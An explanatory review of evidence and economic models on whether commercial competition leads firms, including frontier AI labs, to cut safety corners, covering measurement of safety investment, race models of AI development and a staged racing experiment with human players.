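# Commercial competition and safety corner-cutting: evidence from drugs, car software, social media and frontier AI

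## What is a commercial safety race, and what counts as cutting corners?

A commercial safety race is a rivalry between firms for customers, revenue or a first release, in which a firm may fall behind if it spends time or money on safety. A drug company that adds a trial may reach pharmacies after its competitor. A carmaker that holds back a driver-assistance feature for more road tests may lose buyers to a brand that already sells one. People have worried about such a race in AI for nearly a decade. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, discussed the principle that developers should cooperate to avoid "corner cutting on safety standards", one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles for the field. Today the worry mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them, known as frontier labs.

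According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international group of experts, a company that delays a model for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. Whether firms respond by spending less on safety is a separate question, and it is hard to answer largely because it is unclear what evidence would settle it.

### Market share and arms races

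Commercial rivalry differs from an arms race in ways that matter for safety, though people often describe it as one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military AI arms race and the corporate AI race separately. States in an arms race compete for security, and no court has authority over them, whereas firms compete for money, mostly under a shared legal system. A firm whose product hurts people can lose customers, lawsuits or its licence to sell.

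Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, ask why drug companies do not all race to the bottom on safety when speed to market is worth so much to them. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market forces already make firms in older industries bear more of the cost of a safety failure, but they do not test it. They also think these checks are weaker for AI, partly because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, and partly because little AI-specific regulation existed when they wrote.

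In practice, commercial and military races overlap. Frontier labs work in several countries, and governments increasingly see AI as a strategic asset. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how officials and AI firms cite national security to argue against rules at home. When US Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing on the "AI race", for instance, he said the US should beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers with European-style regulation. If that argument succeeds, it removes one of the checks that distinguish a commercial race from a military one.

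### The prize and the pressure

A race needs a first-mover advantage, which is an extra reward for arriving before rivals, beyond the value of the product itself. The first firm may hold a patent or a secret, tie customers in before they have an alternative, or get early access to scarce hardware, data or researchers. Askell and colleagues point out that firms can also race perpetually, with no finishing line, each trying to stay ahead of the rest.

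Coming first doesn't guarantee an advantage. Latecomers can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for regulators to decide, and some of the business research that Askell and colleagues cite finds that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. Companies gain little by rushing when coming first brings little advantage. Askell and colleagues accept that their argument covers the more pessimistic cases, where the advantage is at least moderate.

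How hard firms compete depends on more than the size of the prize. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who works on AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much a firm's chance of winning rises when it puts slightly more effort into winning and its rival's effort stays the same. If *p(x, y)* is the firm's chance of winning when it puts in effort *x* and its rival puts in *y*, the pressure on the firm is ∂*p*/∂*x*. The pressure is zero in a pure lottery, and close to zero when one firm is so far ahead or behind that extra effort hardly changes the result. It can be very high when the firms are almost level.

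In a hypothetical market, two evenly matched firms each have a 50% chance of releasing first, and one could raise its chance to 60% by skipping a month of tests. In another market, the same shortcut would raise a leader's chance from 97% to 98%. If coming first is worth $1 billion more than coming second, the shortcut is worth $100 million to the evenly matched firm and $10 million to the leader. If the tests would save either firm an expected $50 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the leader runs them and the evenly matched firm skips them, though the two may care about safety equally.

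Dafoe adds that whatever raises one firm's chance of winning lowers the other's, so the firms together put more effort into winning than is good for them. This is an externality, a harm that falls on others and that a firm therefore doesn't fully take into account when making a choice. Here the harm falls on the rival, but safety failures create another externality, which falls on the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the choice of car, as well as the people in it. Liability law can make the manufacturer pay for some of that harm, but only up to what the company can afford, and the harm from a catastrophe could exceed that.

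How much of the problem comes from harm to outsiders is open to dispute. If only customers bore the risk, and could see it, one might expect competition to supply as much safety as they were willing to pay for. Dafoe thinks a race can go wrong even when outsiders bear none of the risk. He compares it to an auction in which every bidder pays its own bid, win or lose. The bidders waste resources competing for the prize, even though nobody else pays. Similarly, a firm might accept more danger to itself to keep up. But he agrees that the race can get much worse when third parties bear the risk.

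### Safety investment and corner-cutting

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that a firm spends to find and reduce the harm its product may do. A firm cuts corners when it spends less on safety than it would have without the rivalry. That is the baseline, not the law, a competitor's spending or an ideal level of care.

So a firm can cut corners while obeying every rule. A monopolist that leaves out a protective device because no customer would pay for it may be underinvesting in safety, but it isn't cutting corners in this sense, because rivalry is not the reason. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whom Conn interviewed, called cutting corners on safety an act of selfishness that puts a private good above the public one. His description attributes a selfish motive to the firm, which the definition here does not require. The level firm in the example above might sincerely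 wish that both firms would slow down.

It is harder to separate safety from ordinary product quality. Work that stops a chatbot from giving wrong medical advice prevents harm, and it also helps sell subscriptions. Dafoe suggests thinking of safety as what remains after setting aside everything that helps performance. Competition would reduce that remaining work first. A firm's official safety budget could then grow even as the part that protects only outsiders shrinks, because the budget also covers plenty of work that customers will pay for.

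### What one can measure

Spending is one measure of corner-cutting, but a lab's total spending on safety can rise while safety's share of the research budget falls. A lab that spends 6% of a $100 million research budget on safety spends $6 million. If the budget grows to $300 million and the share falls to 4%, it spends $12 million. Which figure matters more depends on whether the danger grows along with the rest of the research. Outsiders can seldom calculate either. The research group Epoch AI has broken down the spending of the US lab Anthropic and two Chinese labs, Minimax and Z.ai. It estimates that Anthropic's 2025 expenses were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and development computing, but it doesn't list safety spending separately for any of the three labs.

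Staff numbers are easier to grasp. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that, by a rough estimate, the people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. But a headcount depends heavily on which jobs it includes, and it doesn't show whether those people have the tools they need or the authority to stop a release.

Computing power, or "compute", is an attractive measure because outsiders could in principle check it. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their compute, which the company called "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic's own safety work took about 6% of its research and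 development compute between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, but that figure covers only one week at one company. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the share does not show the total effort, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

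Figures from different labs may not be comparable. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% on top of the computing costs of its other work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), while Anthropic's 6% is a share of a research total. The two percentages therefore don't show that OpenAI does three times as much.

One can also count what the labs publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers soon pointed out that the count had missed a separate site where many of Anthropic's safety posts appear exclusively. They also noted that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so outsiders don't know how much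 research the labs do in total. Finke had already warned that the link between the count and what he wanted to know was dubious.

Testing time is probably the closest measure of what a race puts at risk, because a firm in a hurry can shorten it immediately. But it doesn't measure how thorough the testing was or how much of it is now automated.

The remaining measures concern results. Defect counts are hard to interpret because a firm that tests more will find more defects. Recalls depend on how closely regulators watch and how readily a firm admits problems, so a manufacturer with many recalls may be the more careful one. Injuries are what people ultimately care about, but they depend on more than investment in safety. The number recorded also varies with how many people use the product, what they use it for, how good the hospitals are and whether anyone reports the harm. Injuries can also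 appear years later. For a rare catastrophe, the count stays at zero until the catastrophe happens, which is too late for it to serve as a warning.

### One lab, several answers

A hypothetical lab might double its safety staff, all of whom work on testing, in the same year that it speeds up its releases and halves the time for testing each model.

| Measure | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 50 | 100 |
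| Safety staff as a share of all staff | 10% of 500 | 6.7% of 1,500 |
| Testing time per release | 8 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Person-weeks of testing per release | 400 | 400 |
| Reported injuries | 30 | 60 |
| Injuries per million users | 3 (10 million users) | 1.5 (40 million users) |

The lab can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety team, and a critic can truthfully reply that it has halved its testing time and that injuries have doubled. The total person-weeks of testing are unchanged, but four weeks of testing will miss the faults that appear only after six weeks of continuous use, however many testers there are. The injury rate may have fallen only because the 30 million new users ask for recipes and not for medical advice.

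Even a full set of accurate figures would not be enough to tell whether the lab cut corners, because that depends on what it would have done without rivals. If it would have employed 80 safety staff and kept the eight weeks of testing, or 640 person-weeks per release, then it cut corners. If it would have stayed small, with 20 safety staff and 160 person-weeks per release, then rivalry increased its safety investment, although it shortened the tests.

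### Why cause is hard to show

Researchers can't observe the same firm at the same moment both with and without its rivals, so the natural alternative is to compare markets that have many competitors with markets that have few. But large expected profits attract more rivals and also make each week of delay more expensive, even for a monopolist. Firms in crowded markets could therefore test for less time even if their rivals had no effect on their testing.

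Theory also leaves open whether competition raises or lowers safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter. In the model in Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), competition generally leads firms that build on someone else's AI model to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) seems right that competition does not always reduce safety and that one has to establish its effects in each setting.

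For frontier AI, the data to do so are thin. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, but no indicator's title mentions a safety budget, a headcount or a share of compute. Four of the nine did not return the institute's survey, which included questions about their safety teams. Disclosure has also worsened. The average company score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which lists compute among the major gaps. Anthropic has said that it would expect its figures, including the division of compute, to shift if the labs coordinated on slowing down. That suggests the company thinks its choices depend on its rivals, but it did not say how much its safety work would change or in which direction.

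A natural experiment can get around part of the problem. This is an event that changes rivalry for some firms but not others, for reasons unrelated to safety. Suppose local firms make heaters, and an exclusive licence happens to expire in the north of a country but not in the south. New competitors enter the northern market. Average testing time falls from ten weeks to seven in the north and from ten to nine in the south. The southern drop presumably reflects something that affected everyone, such as better test equipment. Subtracting that one week from the northern drop of three leaves two weeks as the estimated effect of rivalry.

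The estimate depends on two assumptions. The first is that testing in the north would otherwise have followed the same path as in the south, and the second is that nothing else relevant to safety, such as the arrival of a new inspector, changed when the licence ran out. The method suits frontier AI poorly because a handful of labs sell to much the same world market, so an event that increases competition for one lab increases it for nearly all of them. It suits drug research better because drug companies run many separate races at once.

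## Why would rivalry make a firm spend less on safety?

A firm weighing an extra month of tests against a better chance of coming first has to consider what its rival will do, and so does the rival. Economists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Their models can show how two companies that would both prefer to be careful might both hurry, and how dangerous a product would have to be for them to stop hurrying. The models can't show that any real company has cut corners.

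### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can develop its product carefully or fast. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. Each firm that chooses fast also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

A firm's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100. If only one firm goes fast, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72, and the careful firm's is 0.9 × 0.2 × 100 = 18. The table shows one firm's expected payoff in each case.

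| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 50 | 18 |
| Firm is fast | 72 | 40 |

Each firm expects to gain more by going fast, whatever its rival does. It expects 72 instead of 50 if the rival is careful, and 40 instead of 18 if the rival also goes fast. So both go fast and expect 40 each, when they could have expected 50 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though neither firm has misjudged the danger or is indifferent to it. A single owner of both firms would choose to be careful, because the owner would collect the prize whichever firm won.

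If going fast adds enough danger, each firm does better by being careful. Let *w* be the chance that a fast firm beats a careful one, and *d* the chance of disaster that each fast choice adds. Going fast is the better choice if *w*(1 − *d*) is more than ½, whether the rival is careful or fast. With *w* at 0.8, each firm goes fast as long as *d* is below 0.375. If *d* is 0.4, a firm facing a careful rival expects 48 from going fast and 50 from being careful. Against a fast rival it expects 10 from going fast and 12 from being careful, so both firms are careful without any agreement or law.

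But 37.5 points is a very high threshold. At 37 points, both firms still go fast, even though the chance of disaster is 74% and each expects 13 instead of 50. Self-interest restrains the firms in this game only at a level of danger that hardly anyone else would accept.

### Racing to the precipice

Real firms can choose any level of care, not just two, and they often have more than one rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both features in a model that later work on AI races often builds on. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *μ* equally likely. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins.

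The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe win as no better than a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second has an enmity of 1, even if it doesn't hate its rivals.

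The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with shortcuts. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by dropping every precaution. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point rarely changes the result, but if they range from 0 to 0.5, that point matters more than skill.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Suppose a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to a rival with safety *s*. The cut also adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, but only if this team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

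*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or complete safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

The number of teams and the enmity between them are both in the denominator, so an increase in either one lowers safety. Knowledge of capabilities also raises the danger. With *μ* = 2, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
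|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities does harm because teams can tell when a shortcut would help them. A team that knows it is weak also knows that it can't win by skill alone. When every team knows every capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. The leader therefore takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks, and almost none when the lead is close to zero. This fits Dafoe's point that competitive pressure is greatest between firms that are almost level.

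However, extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With *μ* = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. When skill and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own.

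### Do more rivals make it worse?

The result that more teams usually mean more danger depends on the model's assumption that a team suffers from its own shortcuts only if it wins. With ten teams, each expects to win one time in ten, so it gives little weight to the risk it adds.

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) changed that detail and got nearly the opposite result. Each firm in the model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a stronger product, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that ruins every firm. The loosest restrictions in the industry determine the risk, whichever firm wins. The surviving firms compete for a prize, and a parameter *α* determines how strongly the competition favours the best product.

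In one of Polborn's examples, the firm keenest to win values the prize at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe, and *α* is 30, which means a slight edge greatly improves a firm's chance of winning. A developer without rivals would take no risk. By Polborn's formula, the chance of catastrophe is about 42% with two firms, 39% with three, 32% with five and 21% with ten. The risk is always highest with two firms, provided that no firm values the prize above what it would lose in a catastrophe. Adding more firms lowers the risk because a small shortcut is less likely to win the prize against many rivals, while each firm's loss in a catastrophe stays the same.

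These figures describe the safest equilibrium. Polborn also shows that it is always an equilibrium for every firm to be as reckless as possible, because a lone careful firm would weaken its product without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium, the firm that most wants to win sets the level of risk, and the others match it even if they care much less about winning.

So the effect of adding a competitor depends partly on whether only the winner's product can cause harm or any firm's product can. Several labs now run powerful models at the same time, and any of them could have a serious accident, which seems closer to Polborn's assumption. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption would fit better if one system won the race permanently.

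The effect of a new competitor also depends on where its resources come from. Polborn's extra firm brings its own resources. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms. This is the model UChicago News described, in which new entrants push every firm from safety towards speed. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. The shift towards speed makes AGI more likely to lead to catastrophe when it arrives.

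In a hypothetical industry with 90 engineers, a single firm that employed them all might put 30 on speed and 60 on safety. If three firms employed 30 each, each firm might put 20 on speed to keep up with the others. The industry would then have 60 of the 90 engineers working on speed and only 30 on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. They race because a catastrophe would harm them even if they had dropped out. Suppose five firms have equal chances at a prize of 100, and each would lose 60 in a catastrophe. With all five in the race, the chance of catastrophe is 32%. If one firm drops out, it is still 30%. A firm that stays in expects 0.68 × 20 − 0.32 × 60, or about −6. A firm that drops out expects −0.30 × 60, or −18. Dropping out is worse because the firm gives up its chance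 at the prize and still faces nearly all the risk.

An executive who warns the public about AI and goes on building it may therefore be sincere. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where two of the three authors work, concluded that companies asking for regulation may be sincere too, since common rules would relieve the pressure on all of them. It also reported that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can make the race safer, because each can spend more on safety as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but that they reduce the danger below the critical market size and increase it above. A limit on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer but a concentrated one more dangerous.

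### Choosing a speed

In all these models the firms choose once. Actual companies can watch each other for years and speed up or slow down in response. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of full speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms face a hazard, the chance per month of a disaster that ends their profits, given that it hasn't happened yet.

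A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate *β*. (This *α* has nothing to do with Polborn's.) In the simplest version, where the hazard is constant once the leader is ahead of safety, two thresholds separate the possible outcomes:

(1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*.

For example, a month of full-speed development might raise a firm's profits by 4% and lower its rival's by 2%, while safety research moves at half of full speed. The thresholds are then monthly hazards of 1% and 2%.

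Below 1%, two firms that start level with safety research can't sustain a safe pace. Each earns more when both race than when both go slowly, so they face no dilemma. If the public would rather they slowed down, the conflict is mainly between the firms and everyone else. Between 1% and 2%, both would earn more at the safe pace, and they can keep to it if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to race, both race. Above 2%, it no longer makes sense for both always to race, because a leading firm can gain by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does.

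This differs most from the two-firm game at the start in the middle range, where a firm may keep to the safe pace if it is confident that its rival will too. In the earlier game, a firm went fast even if it was sure that its rival would be careful. The safe pace is easier to sustain when safety research is faster, the hazard is higher or firms are more patient, and harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

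The same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, reach a related result in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), using a model where stopping is permanent. They assume that the danger comes from developing the technology further, not from using what already exists. A firm then has reason to stop once the percentage increase in profits from the next step is no greater than the added risk of disaster. Suppose another month of work would always raise a monopolist's profits by 2%, but would raise them by 3% for a firm with an equally advanced rival, because falling behind is costly. If the monthly risk rises gradually, the monopolist stops when it reaches 2%, while two rivals stop somewhere between 2% and 3%.

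Rival firms push the technology further than a monopolist would, but only up to a limit. That limit depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops, and on each knowing that the other is rational. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both may keep racing until a disaster happens.

### The prize and the uncounted risk

A firm in these races wants to beat its rivals to the prize, and it also ignores the part of the danger that falls on them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate these two forces and work out how much each matters.

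Gan's model follows three labs through a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A lab that finishes sooner has better odds of winning a commercial prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three.

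In this model, every lab always spends 5% of its computing power on safety, whether or not it races. Racing instead leaves less time for safety research to make progress before the most capable systems arrive.

A lab will accept a month of delay only if it lowers the danger by enough, and Gan calls this minimum reduction a hurdle. If the three labs followed one rule that maximised their joint profits, the hurdle would be 0.25% a month, because money that arrives later is worth less. A lab that decides for itself counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, since the other two labs bear the rest. That raises the hurdle to 0.75%. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, bringing the hurdle to about 8.3%. Each lab would therefore refuse a month of delay that reduced the danger by 2%, even though the delay would be well worth it for the industry.

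In the main calibration, the racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, the takeoff period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under the common rule, they put only 0.06% into capability research, which lengthens the takeoff period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 6%.

Gan says these figures describe a scenario and are not estimates of any lab's capabilities or of catastrophe risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose exactly that research share. The model is therefore not evidence that racing labs would take 18 months. The 69 months is a result of the model,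 but it depends on all the other numbers.

To divide the responsibility between the two forces, Gan removes them one at a time. The answer depends heavily on which goes first.

| Order of removal | Both forces present | After one removal | After both | Share of the fall due to the contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, then uncounted risk | 75% | 12% | 6% | 91% |
| Uncounted risk, then contest | 75% | 33% | 6% | 39% |

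The order matters because the forces multiply each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed, including better odds of winning, were three times as large. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65% of the fall to the contest. Quoting only the 91% or only the 39% would be misleading, because neither is the "true" figure.

The average depends on the assumed danger. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 69% of the difference in one order and 20% in the other, an average of 44%, which makes the uncounted risk the larger factor. Below about 12%, the calibration fails because impatience and the uncounted risk alone would lead labs to spend more than half their computing power on research. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but the surveys, unlike the model,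 do not assume development at full speed.

In the main version of Gan's model, adding labs makes the race faster. Two labs would put 11% of their computing power into research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four would put in 95%, the most the model allows, with an 81% chance. But this version holds the industry's total danger fixed at any given research share and divides it among the labs, so each lab takes a smaller part of it into account as the industry grows. If each new lab adds its own full danger, the labs need not race harder as their number rises, and beyond three they may slow down. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in all the cases Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

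Both forces disappear if every lab publishes its discoveries immediately, because each lab's research then advances them all together and none can get ahead. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how strong their rivals are but don't get their technology. Gan treats instant publication as an ideal case, since real labs keep some research private and release the rest late.

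### Which assumptions carry the result

These models predict that competition reduces safety only under certain conditions. The two-firm game is simple enough to show what happens when one of those conditions fails.

**Safety slows release.** If each fast choice added 10 points of danger but careful work took no extra time, a fast firm would win only half its races against a careful one. Going fast against a careful rival would then bring 45, less than the 50 from being careful, so both firms would be careful. Going fast is the better choice against a careful rival only if the fast firm wins more than about 56% of the time.

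Most writers on AI races assume that safety work slows development. *Racing to the Precipice* builds this assumption into its scoring of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates that model for firms, explains that high safety standards slow development because they are costly to meet. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that safety work takes. But the size of this tax has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of safety work. For example, a test that catches a fault early may save a firm months of repairs.

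Delay also has to make the product safer. In Gan's model it does, because safety researchers learn something each month. If they learned nothing, slower development would only mean more months of exposure to dangerous systems, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down. Better safety research, however, makes speed more attractive. In the model, making it 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. Because they speed up, the chance falls only to 66%.

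**The prize is large relative to the firm's existing business.** In the two-firm game, a firm can lose only the prize in a disaster, so it would make the same choice for a prize of 1 or 1 million. Real companies usually have more to lose. Suppose each firm also has an existing business worth *B*, which survives defeat but not disaster. Against a careful rival, going fast then brings 0.9 × (80 + *B*), while being careful brings 50 + *B*. Going fast is better only if *B* is less than 220, and the same limit applies against a fast rival. A firm whose existing business is worth more than 2.2 times the prize is careful whatever its rival does.

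By this reasoning, a start-up that depends entirely on one product should take more risks than a conglomerate. Gan's results are consistent with this. If the prize falls from half of the industry's value to a quarter and nothing else changes, the labs cut the share of their computing power that goes into research from 50% to 8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%.

Polborn found, however, that even a very small prize can produce extreme recklessness when the slightest advantage decides the winner. A firm can then greatly improve its chances by accepting a tiny amount of extra risk. The value of a shortcut therefore depends on both the size of the prize and how much the shortcut improves the firm's odds of winning.

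In these models a catastrophe ruins every firm, so each has some reason to be careful. If the harm fell only on the public, going fast would raise a firm's payoff from 50 to 80 against a careful rival and from 20 to 50 against a fast one, so firms would go fast however great the danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to keep to a safe pace if they took any of society's losses into account.

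But shared ruin also removes the reward for being careful. Suppose a disaster ruins only the firm that caused it, and the other firm gets the prize if it survives. At 10 points of danger, both firms still go fast. At 35 points, a careful firm with a fast rival can expect 48, because it wins outright 20% of the time and also gets the prize when the rival's product fails. Going fast would bring it about 44. When the ruin is shared, the same firm at the same danger expects 13 from being careful and 15 from going fast, so it goes fast. Ordinary product failures are often closer to the case where the careful firm takes over the market. When a drug company has to withdraw a medicine, or a carmaker has faulty brakes, its customers can go to a competitor.

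## How do people behave when a race is staged in an experiment?

Game theory assumes that players calculate their best move, which real people don't always do. In an experiment, researchers can set the rules of a race, pay players according to how they do and record every choice. Few experiments closely resemble a commercial safety race. The closest is probably the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026). Its players took a lot of risks, and they took more after their rival took risks, but the design can't show how much of this was due to having a rival at all.

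### The rules of the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and matched them in pairs. Each person played a company racing the other's for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move without knowing the other's choice. They then saw both moves, along with each company's progress, earnings and risk.

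A safe move took a company forward 1 step and an unsafe move took it forward 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. When one player made an unsafe move and the other a safe one, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player earned 0.6. They earned 2 points each if both moves were unsafe and 1 point each if both were safe.

The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last. Under this rule, a race lasts nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and players who finished level split it.

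At the end of the race, the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The winner's actual chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of their moves that were unsafe. With a 60% maximum, someone who won after six unsafe moves in nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything. The loser faced no such risk and kept the points from the individual rounds.

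The table shows what a player could expect to earn by making the same move throughout a race of average length.

| Player's moves | Rival's moves | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

When the maximum setback risk is 10%, unsafe moves earn more points whatever the rival does. When it is 60% or 90%, a player who must make the same kind of move every round does best by matching the rival. But players can mix safe and unsafe moves, and a lead of half a step is enough to win. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe move in nine rounds secures the prize. Under the 60% maximum, that move carries a setback risk of only 6.7% and gives an expected score of 103 points. Always playing safe is therefore easy to exploit in every version.

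### Two predictions that failed

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. But players chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time in both versions.

The researchers also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe moves. To measure it, they had each player choose one of six gambles before the race, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice did not predict how people played.

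The researchers added the version with a 10% maximum after seeing that many people started with an unsafe move. Players in that version chose the unsafe move 64% of the time, significantly more often than in the other two versions. However, the groups took part at different times and differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison. About 69% of the players in the 10% version came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% version. When the researchers controlled for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

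People responded weakly, if at all, to a ninefold increase in the maximum risk, from 10% to 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model of the game, in which strategies that earn more become more common. The model produces a much stronger response when earnings strongly influence which strategies spread, with nearly all moves unsafe at a 10% maximum and nearly all safe at 90%. It fits the players' behaviour best when earnings have hardly any influence.

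### The rival's last move

After seeing that their preregistered hypotheses had failed, the researchers looked for patterns in the 2,888 decisions that 338 players made from the second round onwards. Exploratory analyses like this are more likely to find patterns by chance, so the results need a new experiment to confirm them.

They used logistic regression, a method for estimating how different factors go with the odds of a choice. A positive coefficient means that unsafe moves become more likely. These are the two main results in three versions of the analysis:

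| Factor | Leaving out the player's first move | Including the first move | Giving each pair its own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was unsafe | 0.640 (*p* = 0.001) | 0.607 (*p* = 0.002) | 0.282 (*p* = 0.057) |
| Each step the player is ahead | −0.238 (*p* = 0.113) | −0.296 (*p* = 0.048) | −0.286 (*p* = 0.064) |

The *p*-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if the factor had no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its *p*-value is below 0.05. A coefficient of 0.607 would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to about 65%.

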